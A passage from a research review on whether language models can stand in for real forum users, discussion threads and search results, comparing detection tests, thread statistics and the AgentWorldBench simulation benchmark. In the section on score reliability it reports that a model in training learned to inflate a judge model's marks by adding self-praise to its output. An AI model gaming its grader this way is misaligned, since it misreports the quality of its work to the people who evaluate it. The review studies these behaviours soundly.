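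Sharma and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the rewritten posts, so Reddit users might show the same bias. Some evidence suggests that models exaggerate it. In *Social Sycophancy*, the models were more likely than usual to fail to blame a poster whom the community had blamed when the post mentioned a husband or boyfriend, and less likely when it mentioned a wife or girlfriend.

Chatbots differ from forums in how they side with the user, and people tend to like this. In experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that people trusted and preferred a chatbot that took their side, even though it made them less willing to repair a conflict. In the 2025 preprint of the same study, participants rated its answers about 9% higher in quality. Training a chatbot on what users like may therefore make it a worse stand-in for a forum whose members are willing to criticize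 a stranger's behavior.

### Form

Chatbots write longer answers than people do, but the size of the difference depends on the forum. On Stack Overflow, ChatGPT's answers averaged 266 tokens and people's averaged 214. On r/AskDocs, ChatGPT averaged 211 words and the doctors 52. People's answers also vary more in length. On Stack Overflow, the standard deviation was 246 tokens for human answers and 88 for ChatGPT's.

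Its answers are also more orderly. On Ruben and colleagues' three-point scale, the chatbot scored 2.04 for structure (step-by-step guidance and a clear breakdown of what to do), compared with 1.29 for the doctors. The largest difference was in how rushed the answers seemed, with the doctors scoring 2.42 and the chatbot 1.11. The doctors were slightly more inclined to tell patients what to do.

On Stack Overflow questions, ChatGPT used 72% fewer swear words than people did, 60% fewer internet abbreviations such as "btw", and 83% fewer fillers such as "I mean". Only 2 of its 2,000 answers had a negative tone, compared with 21 of the human ones. Most of the accepted human answers were also positive, so the difference in tone is smaller than Stack Overflow's reputation for rudeness might suggest. The comparison did not include comments or rejected answers, which may contain more of the rudeness.

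These habits make direct answers easy to recognise. The twelve programmers picked out ChatGPT's answer 81% of the time, mostly from its language, layout and length. In the medication study, raters at three levels of expertise identified at least 69 of 70 chatbot answers. A researcher could ask for shorter and less polished text, but matching the average length would not reproduce the variation among real answers. Doctors' answers on r/AskDocs averaged 52 words, but half had between 17 and 62, and some were far longer.

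## How closely do simulated forum discussions match real ones?

A discussion is harder to imitate than a single answer because the model has to write as several people who may disagree. Researchers have tested simulated threads by asking readers to pick out the real one, training software to do the same, and comparing statistics across hundreds of threads. Readers often choose wrong, but the software and the statistics usually reveal clear differences.

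### Can readers tell the difference?

Park and colleagues ran an early test in *Social Simulacra* (2022). They used GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, to fill planned online communities with invented conversations, so that designers could look for problems before opening a site. Readers who tried to pick out the AI-written conversations were right 59% of the time, not much better than guessing.

However, crowdworkers wrote the human conversations in that test. As Bouleimen and colleagues point out, Park's team had recruited them to write follow-ups to real Reddit comments. Someone who takes a job writing comments may have less to say than someone who chose to reply, so we can't tell from the result how GPT-3 compares with Reddit users.

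For their Collective Turing Test, Bouleimen and colleagues used real Reddit threads from December 2023, after the training cutoffs of both GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, so neither model was likely to have seen them. For each real comment, a fresh copy of the model received the post and the simulated comments so far, and wrote a replacement of about the same length. The researchers prompted it to behave like a Reddit user but gave it no personality or examples. Participants then saw the real and simulated threads side by side, with the same usernames and layout, and chose the one they thought people had written.

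The 203 participants who passed the attention checks made 1,205 judgements. They chose the real thread 61% of the time. The figure was 66% for pairs with a GPT-4o thread and 56% for pairs with a Llama 3 thread.

The paper compares the 39% with the 30% error rate often treated as the pass mark in Alan Turing's original test. But people who couldn't tell the threads apart would be wrong half the time, so 50% is a more useful benchmark. If judges either recognised the real thread or guessed, they recognised it in about 22% of pairs, since 0.22 + 0.78 × 0.5 = 0.61, the share of correct answers. The same calculation gives 32% for GPT-4o and 12% for Llama 3.

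The experiment found no steady effect of thread length, though longer threads might give a model more chances to slip up. Judges did better with eight comments than with one, but with 16 they did little better than guessing. They may have got tired or stopped reading closely.

The researchers analysed the explanations of the 58 most successful judges to find out what gave the models away. Style came up in 82.5% of these, content in 49.1%, and format, such as the length of comments, in 17.5%. The paper is inconsistent about the most common complaint. The text lists missing humour and sarcasm first, but the table gives the same percentage for overly polished or robotic wording.

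About a fifth of these judges noticed that the simulated users lacked personality or agreed with one another too much. Others felt that personal opinions and experience were missing. Some said the simulated comments were too long, although the researchers had matched their lengths to those of the real ones. Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that the simulated comments conveyed less in the same number of words.

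The experiment used only 14 posts, because a technical fault removed the two about films. It also tested only the wording of the comments. The simulated threads copied the real ones in how many comments there were, who replied to whom, and roughly how long each comment was, so the models could not get any of these wrong.

### What can a classifier detect?

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) replaced the human judges with software. They collected replies from X, Bluesky (a similar social network) and the Reddit community r/politics. Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, then wrote replies to the same messages. Each model received a description of the user it was imitating, which GPT-4o had written from 100 of that user's earlier replies.

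The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish human replies from simulated ones, using equal numbers of each, and tested it on replies it hadn't seen. It was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform, compared with 50% for guessing. It was least accurate on replies from X.

Some of this accuracy may come from the experiment's instructions. The models had to answer in one sentence, while people on r/politics can write as much as they like. Word count was one of the features that best separated human from simulated text on Reddit and Bluesky.

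Emotional language also differed, so length cannot be the whole explanation. A measure of toxicity, meaning insulting or hateful language, was among the most useful clues for telling nearly all the models' writing from people's. Bouleimen and colleagues report that earlier work by Pagan's group found that models use considerably less toxic language than people do. The models also differed from people in how often they used words for affection, optimism and other positive emotions. On Reddit, every model differed significantly on at least 12 of the 20 word categories that most often separated models from people.

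Base models were harder to detect than instruction-tuned ones. Pagan and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning gives a model regular stylistic patterns that a classifier can learn. Size made little difference. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) did no better than the version with 8 billion. However, the study tested no other large models and none of the leading commercial ones.

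A model can also be hard to detect without matching people closely. Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus were among the hardest models for the classifier to detect, but they were also among those that differed from people on the most word categories.

### Do simulated users say what real users said?

Pagan and colleagues also measured whether each simulated reply meant the same as the real one. Where BERTScore compares texts token by token, their software turned each whole reply into a single vector and compared the two vectors by cosine similarity:

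cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies matching numbers in the two vectors and adds the results. Dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths means that only their directions affect the score. With vectors of just two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. In practice the vectors contain many more numbers, and a higher score means the texts are closer in meaning.

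The median similarity was about 0.2 on X and 0.3 on Bluesky, with Reddit in between. Tomašević and colleagues, who made their vectors with the same software, treat scores above 0.5 as a sign of related topics. By that standard, a typical simulated reply had little to do with what the user really wrote.

People answer the same post in different ways, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model imitates them poorly. One person may joke about a news story while another complains about the newspaper. Pagan and colleagues don't report how similar two real replies to the same message are, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the model. The models also lacked some of the conversation that the real users could see.

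### Do examples and further training help?

Pagan and colleagues tried to make the simulated replies harder to detect by adding several kinds of help, one at a time. The written description of the user made almost no difference, and for some models it made the replies slightly easier to detect. Adding ten of the user's earlier replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding related posts from the user's history lowered it by another 2 to 10 points. Finally, fine-tuning, or further training on the platform's real replies, helped some instruction-tuned models but often made base models easier to detect.

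Even when the researchers used the best combination and chose the most human-looking of 20 drafts, the classifier was right about 70–80% of the time. Fewer word categories differed, but the models' posts still differed from human ones in positive emotion on X and Bluesky and in negative emotion on Reddit.

As the simulated replies became harder to detect, their median similarity in meaning to the real replies fell from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit and from 0.18 to 0.16 on X. Choosing the draft closest in meaning to the real reply raised the median to 0.36 on Reddit and 0.32 on X, but didn't consistently make the replies harder to detect. This method also requires the real reply, which a researcher who needs a simulation usually doesn't have.

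Sounding human and saying what the human said seem to be nearly unrelated goals, so improving one does little for the other. In Pagan and colleagues' results, the most human-looking of the 20 drafts was also the closest in meaning in about 5–10% of cases, and chance alone would give 5%. They conclude that the two goals compete, but if so, the same draft should have been best on both less often than chance.

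Fine-tuning had a clearer benefit in a study of political posts on X. In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, three posts with a user's replies and had it write that user's reply to a fourth. They compared the ordinary model, working only from this prompt, with a version they had fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. They did this separately in English and German.

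A classifier then sorted the replies by whether they came from a human, a prompted model or a fine-tuned model. Random guessing would give an F1 score of about 0.33, and perfect sorting would give 1.

| Source of the reply | F1 in English | F1 in German |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Human | 0.65 | 0.67 |

The prompted replies were the easiest to identify. They used more complicated sentences, covered more topics and expressed positive emotion more often than the human ones. A simple classifier that looked only at the words in each reply could identify most of the English prompted replies, with a score of 0.78. The fine-tuned replies were much closer to the human ones, but the classifier still told the two apart better than chance.

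This result fits with the findings of Pagan and colleagues, although they were less positive about fine-tuning. In their earlier study, instruction-tuned models such as Qwen3 8B gained most from fine-tuning. However, Münker and colleagues tested only this model and gave it only three earlier replies from each user.

In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, the same group (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at what fine-tuning improves. They gave three small models up to 29 of a user's earlier replies, a biography that another model had written from those replies, or both. The replies were more useful than the biography, which added nothing after fine-tuning. This agrees with Pagan's results and counts against the common practice of telling a model to be "a conservative voter" and assuming that it will write like one.

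In English, fine-tuning brought the replies closer to the real ones in both wording and meaning. In German, it improved the wording but hardly changed the meaning. In Luxembourgish, which probably makes up very little of the models' training text, it improved the form of the replies, but all three models moved further from what the users had said. One model's replies had been almost three times as long as the real ones, and after fine-tuning they were only about 8% too long.

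A fine-tuned model can also get the attitude of a reply wrong in English. When somebody complained about a meeting that could have been an email, the real user replied "Story of my life." The fine-tuned model wrote "You should be grateful you have a job." Both are short, casual and believable on X, but the real reply sympathises with the person while the model's tells them off. A researcher counting how often users support one another would get the wrong answer from the model's reply.

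### How do whole threads compare?

Single replies can't show whether a simulated discussion develops like a real one. *ThreadBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), earlier titled *MiroBench*, tests this with 9,817 Reddit threads about cameras, health, films, news and other subjects.

A simulated thread can be unrealistic even when every comment is fluent. In one example, someone has trouble signing in to a streaming service. In the real thread, one user describes a way round the limit on shared accounts, and another suggests casting from a phone. The first user replies that casting reduces the picture quality, and someone else complains, "Just get your own subscription!" In the simulated thread, one user after another agrees that the app is "being weird", and most mention that it worked yesterday. The simulated comments also vary much less in length.

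ThreadBench uses 12 measures to compare sets of threads:

- three for how much the comments resemble one another in wording and meaning
- two for personal stories and the variety of emotions
- four for politeness, neutrality, rudeness and open disagreement
- three for how deep the replies go, how widely they spread and how much comments vary in length

For each subject, the researchers calculated these measures for 150 simulated and 150 real threads. They then ran two statistical tests on each measure. The Mann–Whitney test checks whether the values in one set tend to be higher than those in the other. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks for the largest gap between the two distributions:

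D = max_x |F_real(x) − F_sim(x)|

F(x) is the share of threads that score x or less. If 60% of real threads and 20% of simulated ones have an average reply depth of 1.2 or less, D is at least 0.4. A simulator passes a measure when neither test finds a significant difference.

Simulated threads can pass both tests and still differ from real ones. With 150 threads on each side, the second test can miss a gap of about 15 percentage points. When Yu and colleagues compared random sets of real threads, the sets passed both tests 94.3% of the time, so even a perfect simulator would be expected to fail a measure now and then.

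The two existing simulators they tested, OASIS and SynthPAI, did far worse. Each passed at most two of the 12 measures on any subject, and often none. But their developers built them for other purposes. OASIS, which simulates a social network where software agents follow one another and see recommended posts, is for studying how information and opinions spread. SynthPAI, which writes Reddit-style comments from invented personal profiles, is for studying how much a comment reveals about its author.

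Yu and colleagues' own method, ThreadPDG, did much better. Its planner analyzes a real thread and sets out what each comment in a new thread should contribute. Its writer then produces the comments. The system repeats this up to three times and combines the best branches, where a branch is a comment and all the replies beneath it.

| Model used by ThreadPDG | Measures passed with one draft | Measures passed with up to three drafts |
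|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33–58% | 67–92% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25–67% | 58–100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17–33% | 17–42% |

The ranges cover the eight subjects. The paper's headline result of 58–100% leaves out GPT-4o mini. The method performed far worse with that model, so the choice of model matters as well as the planning.

Some of ThreadPDG's success comes from its planner copying the pattern of replies and the target lengths from the real threads. Reply depth should therefore match the real threads no matter which model does the writing. With GPT-4o mini, the method passed the reply-depth test on all eight subjects but failed most of the other measures.

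Much of the remaining gain comes from choosing branches by the same measures the researchers then use to score the result. They used separate sets of real threads for choosing and testing, so the system couldn't simply fit the test threads. But a high score still mainly shows that the method can match real threads on these 12 measures, and is weaker evidence that its threads are realistic in other ways. Even when branches were chosen this way, ThreadPDG often failed to match real threads on politeness, disagreement and length.

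The same problem is worse in *CARD* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a related system for simulating discussions of credit cards. For each of 150 Reddit posts, the system planned a simulated thread from a real thread about a similar situation. It then rewrote comments until the statistical tests no longer found a difference, or until it had made seven attempts on a measure.

With its two best models, CARD produced discussions that did not differ significantly from real ones in 22 of 24 tests (91.7%). The best result for SynthPAI was 37.5%, and for OASIS 4.2%. With each of its two best models, CARD passed six or seven of the 12 measures before rewriting and 11 afterwards. With GPT-4o mini, it passed five both before and after, despite more than 121,000 rewrites.

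Rewriting a comment to improve a statistic can change its meaning. In an example from the paper, a comment about a food delivery credit says that "pickup usually stretches it further", meaning that the credit buys more if the customer collects the food. The software replaced it because it shared too many words with nearby comments. The accepted version scores better for variety but gives the opposite advice, saying that "pickup often raises the price".

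Yu and colleagues acknowledge that CARD models how people communicate and doesn't check whether the threads match the content of real ones. They leave topics, claims and factual accuracy to future work. A bank could therefore simulate a discussion with a realistic amount of disagreement without reliably learning what its customers disagree about.

### Why do readers miss what the statistics find?

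Differences between the experiments explain part of the gap. In the Collective Turing Test, people compared whole threads from two large models, with the length of each comment matched to a real one. Pagan's classifier classified single replies, mostly from much smaller models, without length matching. The two figures alone don't show that software is better than people by 20 or 30 percentage points.

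ThreadBench gives a fairer comparison because it applied both kinds of test to the same simulators. It showed 436 people pairs of real and simulated threads about the same post, and let them answer that they couldn't tell which was real. By majority vote, people failed to distinguish ThreadPDG's threads from real ones in 78.7% of pairs. But they also failed in 61.1% of pairs for OASIS and 58.7% for SynthPAI, even though those simulators failed nearly all the statistical measures.

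In OASIS, none of the comments replied to another comment, whereas 46% of real comments did. The difference is obvious across hundreds of threads, but a reader who sees one flat thread has little reason to suspect it is simulated, because many real threads also have few such replies.

A shortage of disagreement is also hard to spot in a single thread but easy to see across many. Suppose that 20% of replies in real threads disagree with the previous comment, compared with 5% in simulated ones. About a third of real threads with five replies would contain no disagreement, so a friendly thread could easily be real. But across 150 such threads, there would be about 150 disagreements in the real set and fewer than 40 in the simulated one.

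A classifier can do well even with single replies because it has learned from thousands of labelled examples and can combine many weak clues, such as slightly longer words or a little too much optimism, none of which would convince a reader on its own. Participants in the Collective Turing Test judged only six pairs each. Pagan and colleagues add that people tend to judge whether a text is plausible on the surface and miss differences in emotion and structure.

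People notice model-written text when the clues are strong enough. Programmers usually recognised ChatGPT's answers to Stack Overflow questions, but ChatGPT was answering directly, not writing as a forum user. Telling a model to write as a forum user removes some of the most obvious signs but leaves many of the differences that matter to researchers counting opinions, emotions or arguments.

### Can a model reproduce a whole forum?

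On a forum, some people post every day, most appear once or twice, and a few set the tone. Tomašević and colleagues tested whether artificial users in a simulation of Voat would produce these patterns over a month.

The researchers started each run with 50 artificial users, then added and removed users every day at rates based on the real technology forum. Each user had an age, an education level, a few interests, a right-of-centre political outlook and a higher or lower tendency to be toxic. The users could share links from a list of 1,000 from Voat. They had no memory of their own and saw at most three earlier items in a thread before replying.

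The researchers compared the averages from 30 simulated months with those from 30 real ones:

| Measure | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 610 | 591 |
| Users active each day | 37.3 | 32.7 |
| Opening posts | 593 | 569 |
| Comments | 904 | 733 |
| Posts and comments per thread | 2.53 | 2.25 |
| Toxicity score, from 0 to 1 | 0.143 | 0.119 |
| Opening posts by the most active 1% of users (median) | 5.1% | 30.4% |
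| Pairs of users who interacted more than once | 5.9% | 8.7% |

The first three measures agree within the study's margin of error. However, the researchers had set population growth and the likelihood of posting to fit Voat. Although they used separate months for the settings and the comparison, the match mainly shows that the settings worked.

How activity is divided among users is a better test, and the simulation did badly on it. On Voat, a handful of very active people wrote almost a third of the opening posts. The simulated forum had no such group, partly because the researchers limited how much each user could do in a round. Its central users also formed a larger, more loosely connected group and returned to the same people less often. The simulated users had no memory, so they couldn't recognise people they had argued with before or continue an old argument.

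#### Topics

Software grouped the simulated threads into about 24 topics per run, and 99.6% of those topics resembled at least one from the real forum, Voat. Tomašević and colleagues describe this as nearly complete coverage of topics. However, the percentage measures how rarely the artificial users talked about something Voat's users didn't, not how much of what Voat's users talked about came up in the simulation.

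Coverage in that second sense is the share of real topics that appear in the simulation. The paper doesn't report this share, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. The researchers found 140 topics in a sample of 10,000 real threads. If each simulated topic matched a different real one, a single run would cover only about 17% of the real topics. The true figure could be higher, because one broad simulated topic may resemble several narrower real ones. The comparison is also uneven, since each run had only about 580 threads.

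The study's setup also helped the simulated users stay on subject. Their links came from the real forum, and the researchers chose their interests from a list of ten technology subjects, such as privacy, electric vehicles and artificial intelligence. Most of the topics that matched best were on that list.

Individual texts matched less closely. The researchers paired each simulated comment with the most similar comment in the entire Voat record, and the average cosine similarity was 0.57. For opening posts it was 0.61. Both scores suggest related subjects, but they can't be compared with Pagan's scores of 0.2 to 0.3, because they come from the best matches in a very large collection, whereas Pagan's compare each simulated reply with one particular real reply.

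#### Toxicity

The overall toxicity scores look fairly close because they combine two larger errors in opposite directions. Simulated opening posts were about 3.8 times as toxic as real ones, with an average score of 0.116 compared with 0.031, while simulated comments were only about 0.85 times as toxic as real comments. Real Voat users tended to share a link in neutral terms and become hostile in the replies.

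The uncensored model, the personalities and the prompts for opening posts together seem to have produced hostility in the wrong place. In shorter, ten-day runs, giving the users neutral personalities reduced average toxicity by 46.7%, while removing only their political views had little effect. The simulated forum's toxicity therefore depends heavily on how researchers describe its users' personalities.

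This error would mislead anyone using the simulated forum to test moderation. Screening opening posts would remove far more abuse than it would on Voat, so it would look more useful than it is. Screening replies would look less useful than it is, because the simulated replies contain too little hostility.

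## Can a language model reproduce a real page of search results?

A simulated thread can be useful even if nobody wrote its posts, but a simulated search result is wrong if it points to a page that doesn't exist. If someone searches for "Big Eyes 2014 film directed by Tim Burton", a faithful simulation has to list the same pages as the search engine, in the same order. Each result needs the page's title, its address and a snippet (the few lines that show what the page contains), and the facts in the snippets have to be right. If the person then searches for the film's cast, the new results have to agree with the first ones.

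A model can get parts of a results page right from general knowledge. Searches for films usually bring up Wikipedia, IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes, and the address of a Wikipedia article usually follows from its title. But IMDb addresses identify each film by a number, and a model that hasn't memorised the number can only make up a plausible one.

### Documents and addresses written from memory

Early attempts to replace search with a language model did not try to reproduce a real results page. In *Generate rather than Retrieve* (2022), a model wrote a background document about a question and then used it to answer the question. The document only had to contain the answer and did not need to match any real document.

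Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Built-in Autoregressive Search Engines*, showed models a few questions paired with web addresses, then had them write addresses for new questions. Nearly 90% of the documents at those addresses contained a correct answer. This figure doesn't show how many of the addresses existed. It also doesn't show whether a search engine would have returned the same pages, since many pages can answer the same factual question.

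Models often give the right website but the wrong page. In *Secure or Suspect?* (2025), models that write code had to name packages for the programming language Go. Programmers usually identify these packages by web address and host a lot of Go code on GitHub. The models correctly placed many packages on GitHub but made up more than half of the GitHub addresses. The test was narrow and included very small models, so the rate may not apply to ordinary web pages.

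Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) measured invented web addresses on a larger scale in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. They collected the addresses that ten commercial systems cited in research reports and tried to open each one. If an address failed, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted it as a dead link if the archive had a copy, and as invented if it didn't. The share of invented addresses ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's Deep Research mode.

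This method counts a real page as invented if the page disappeared before anyone archived it, and an invented address as real if it happens to lead somewhere. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), which uses a similar method, therefore describes addresses with no archived copy as only "likely" invented.

The systems tested by Rao and colleagues could also search the web, so a model working from memory would probably invent more addresses. The researchers suspect, but could not confirm, that four OpenAI models in the study, including GPT-4.1, wrote addresses without taking them from search results. None of these models' failed addresses had an archived copy, which is consistent with that suspicion. Between 5.4% and 8.8% of all the addresses they gave were invented.

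A researcher can find most invented addresses by checking them. When three newer models had a tool to check addresses, fewer than 1% of the addresses in their final answers were confirmed as broken. However, a check can only show that a page exists, and a simulated results page can contain only real pages that the search engine would never have listed.

### How AgentWorldBench tests simulated search

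The most direct evidence about whole search results comes from AgentWorldBench, which Alibaba's Qwen team released with *Qwen-AgentWorld* (June 2026). The benchmark tests how well a model can predict what a software agent will see after it acts. It has 2,170 test cases in seven domains, and about a fifth of the cases involve search.

To collect real results, the team had Claude Opus 4.6 carry out search tasks with two tools, one that takes a query and returns a numbered list of results with addresses, titles and snippets, and one that takes an address and returns the contents of the page. The team recorded every request and response. They took the first step, the last step and three random steps in between from each recording, then kept a random half of those steps as test cases.

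In each case, the model being tested receives the real record up to that point and the agent's next request. It then writes what it expects the tool to return, without using the tool. Another model, GPT-5.2, compares this prediction with the real response and gives it a mark from 1 to 5 on each of five dimensions. For search, these are:

- **Format:** whether the output has the right layout, such as numbered results with an address, title and snippet
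- **Factuality:** whether the facts and sources match the real ones
- **Consistency:** whether similar queries produce broadly consistent results, and whether a page has the same contents when the agent opens it again
- **Realism:** whether the results are relevant and in a believable order
- **Quality:** whether all the necessary results are there, especially the top ones, without too much extra text

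The benchmark converts the average mark to a score from 0 to 100. *Qwen-AgentWorld* doesn't print the formula, but one model scored 18.78 on search, which would be impossible if the lowest mark of 1 became 20. The scores therefore fit a scale on which 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 100:

score = 25 × (average mark − 1)

Each dimension counts equally, so good presentation can make up for wrong facts. Suppose a simulated page gets 5 each for format and consistency but only 1 each for factuality, realism and quality. Its average mark is 2.6, which gives a score of 40. That score is higher than any model's average for search.

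### How well did the models do?

The Qwen team tested 16 models, including two it had trained specifically for simulation. The table shows how some of them scored on search and two other domains. In the tool-call domain, a model predicts how an outside service, such as a database, will respond. In the software domain, it predicts what happens when an agent reads, edits or runs code.

| Model | Search | Tool calls | Software |
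|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 37.82 | 68.24 | 68.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.26 | 70.10 | 66.29 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-35B | 36.69 | 64.79 | 65.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35.14 | 54.93 | 64.10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 30.81 | 68.31 | 64.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.21 | 59.07 | 59.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.30 | 69.90 | 64.55 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25.98 | 57.87 | 47.58 |

Search was the hardest domain for every model. The best search score was 37.82, while the best score in each of the other domains was at least 54. The best search score corresponds to an average mark of about 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the best score on tool calls.

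The two Qwen3.5 models are the Qwen-AgentWorld models before simulation training, which raised the search score by 7 points for the larger model and almost 11 for the smaller one. The team first trained the models on a large collection of real interactions between agents and software, along with specialist texts on subjects such as law and medicine. It then gave them examples of reasoning about what a tool would return, and finally rewarded them for accurate predictions.

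The gain doesn't necessarily mean that the models learned which pages a search engine would return. In a separate experiment, the Qwen team put another Qwen model through the final stage of training using only terminal sessions, in which an agent types commands to a computer. Its search score rose from 20.2 to 32.0, although terminal sessions contain little information about search results. The team thinks the model learned general lessons about how environments respond to actions. It may also have become better at using what it already knew, or at laying out its answers.

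### Why is search so hard to simulate?

In many software tasks, the model can work out the answer from earlier steps. If an agent writes three lines to a file and then opens the file, the model only has to repeat those lines. But a list of search results depends on which pages the search engine has indexed and how it ranks them, and the model doesn't have access to either. It has to rely on what its training data contained about the web, which has changed since the training cutoff.

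This fits the marks across all seven domains, where GPT-5.2 and two other judge models each rated format and consistency highest and factuality lowest. Factuality improved the most in relative terms during the final stage of training, but it remained the lowest-rated dimension.

The marking rules may also widen the gap between search and the other domains. For terminal sessions, the team told the judge to accept any reasonable answer about things the model couldn't know. If an agent lists the contents of a folder that existed before the session, the model can invent sensible file names without losing marks. The search instructions have no such general exception, even though the model can't see the search engine's index either. Facts and sources in the real response "must match exactly", so a list of sensible but different articles would lose marks.

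The scores don't show how much of the gap comes from stricter marking. But a researcher who wants to know which websites people find when they search for a medicine needs the stricter marking, because a list of websites they might plausibly have found would be no use.

Under the judge's instructions, sources have to match, but dates and addresses need only be "plausible". A simulated result could therefore name the right website and give a made-up address with little penalty. In its example of a search for *Big Eyes*, the Qwen team describes an IMDb number that the model wrote partway through training as "plausible but synthetic". Later in training, the model wrote a different number, put the sources in a more natural order and included more of the details in the real snippets. These changes make the results more realistic, but an address with the wrong number will still lead to the wrong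 film or to no film.

### How reliable are the scores?

The scores depend on which model is the judge. When Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 marked the same predictions, Gemini gave the highest scores and GPT-5.2 the lowest. A score of 37.82 therefore doesn't mean that 37.82% of a results page was correct.

The judges agreed much more about which models were better. The Qwen team compared their rankings using Spearman's correlation:

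ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d_i is the difference between the ranks that two judges gave model i. Identical rankings give a ρ of 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. The three pairs of judges had correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. With 16 models, a correlation of 0.92 means that two judges' ranks for the same model typically differed by about two places. The judges would probably agree that GPT-5.4 is better at simulation than the weakest models. The order of the top three on search is much less certain, because they are only 1.1 points apart.

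Agreement between judges also doesn't show that they are right, because they could all make the same mistakes. The team chose GPT-5.2 because it was the best at telling real responses from simulated ones when given a pair in random order. This is evidence that it can detect small differences, but not that its marks match those of a person who knows what the results are for.

The two Qwen-AgentWorld models may have an advantage, because the team trained them using the same five dimensions. In the final stage, marks from a judge model made up 90% of the reward, and checks by ordinary software made up the rest. The model being trained learned to raise its marks by adding praise to its own output, such as a statement that an operation had succeeded "with all fields correctly populated", so the team changed the training to prevent this. The judge in training was presumably not GPT-5.2, because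 the training used no outputs from outside services, according to Qwen's model card for the smaller model. Even with a different judge, training on the same marking scheme may raise a model's score above what its general ability would suggest.

A second set of tests gives a different ranking. Here, software checked whether simulated search responses followed special instructions and stayed consistent with a long history:

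| Model | Followed instructions | Stayed consistent | Judge's search score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 80.9% | 29.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.5% | 63.4% | 37.26 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.8% | 67.2% | 30.81 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 56.1% | 61.8% | 37.82 |

On both checks, Qwen-AgentWorld-397B did worse than the version without simulation training, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best. These checks don't compare the results with a real search, so they don't contradict the judge's scores. They do show that the model with the best overall score isn't the best for every simulation. Claude Opus 4.6 might be better for a search session that needs to remain consistent over many queries.

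### What does the benchmark leave out?

The search score combines two tasks, predicting a list of results and predicting the contents of a page. One may be much harder than the other, since a model might correctly list a newspaper's review of *Big Eyes* without being able to reproduce the review. A more direct test of a results page would count how many of the real top ten addresses appeared in the simulated top ten, and then compare their order.

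The benchmark also compares each prediction with a single recorded response. Real search results change as websites publish new pages and search engines adjust their rankings, so even a real search repeated a month later would lose marks. Scoring repeated real searches the same way would show how high a simulation could reasonably score.

All the queries came from Claude Opus 4.6 as it worked through research tasks. People search for different things, and many of their queries are short or name a website they want to visit. Results for these queries might be easier for a model to simulate than results for an agent's more specific ones. The tool also returns a plain list, so the scores don't measure whether a model could reproduce the advertisements, maps, videos and AI-written summary that a person using a search engine may see.

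Finally, the benchmark gives models more help than they would have in practice. After the first step, their input includes the real results of earlier searches, which may mention the same pages or facts as the next response. A model simulating a whole session would have only its own earlier results, so one invented fact could affect all the later ones. In training, the Qwen team also gave its models the answer the agent was looking for and instructed them not to reveal it. A researcher simulating a search to learn something new can't supply that answer.

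### Have newer models improved?

Developers have released much stronger models since June 2026, but none appears to have a published AgentWorldBench search score. In October, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the benchmark in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* to test a system that looks up records of past interactions before predicting a response. This improved predictions on all five dimensions, but the test covered only four of the benchmark's domains, and search was not one of them.

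Another benchmark suggests that general simulation ability has improved quickly. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,632 tasks involving code, business software, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue. A prediction passes only if it correctly describes what the real software would do. GPT-6 Astra passed 49.57% of the tasks, compared with 25.18% for GPT-5.5 and 20.04% for Claude Opus 4.8. Qwen-AgentWorld-35B, which had come close to GPT-5.4 on AgentWorldBench's search tasks, passed only 14.46%.

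These results don't transfer directly to search. Most of GPT-6 Astra's lead over the next model came from tasks in which an action had indirect effects on other parts of the software. Predicting those effects requires carefully tracking what has changed, while predicting search results depends more on knowledge of the web. Saban and colleagues also ran every task on a fixed version of the software to keep the correct answer the same, which isn't possible with a live search engine. The best current models would probably score above 37.82 on search, but their training data still wouldn't include pages that appeared after the cutoff.

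A developer can also train a simulator directly on real search responses. *Seer* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) trained one on the responses that research agents received from tools while searching and reading. The simulator receives only the current request, so it can't check its results against those it gave earlier.

*Seer* doesn't need exact simulated results because it uses them only to choose an action. An agent suggests several actions, the simulator predicts what each would return, and another model estimates which is most useful. The system then discards the predictions and carries out only the chosen action with the real tool. A wrong prediction may lead the agent to choose a poor search, but the agent never uses the predicted result as evidence. On GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tool use, this method raised one small model's accuracy from 13.6% to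 41.7%. Other systems, such as *SSRL* (2025), replace the search engine with a language model while training an agent, and their simulated results don't have to match a real page either.

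## How much of what a real search finds does a model leave out?

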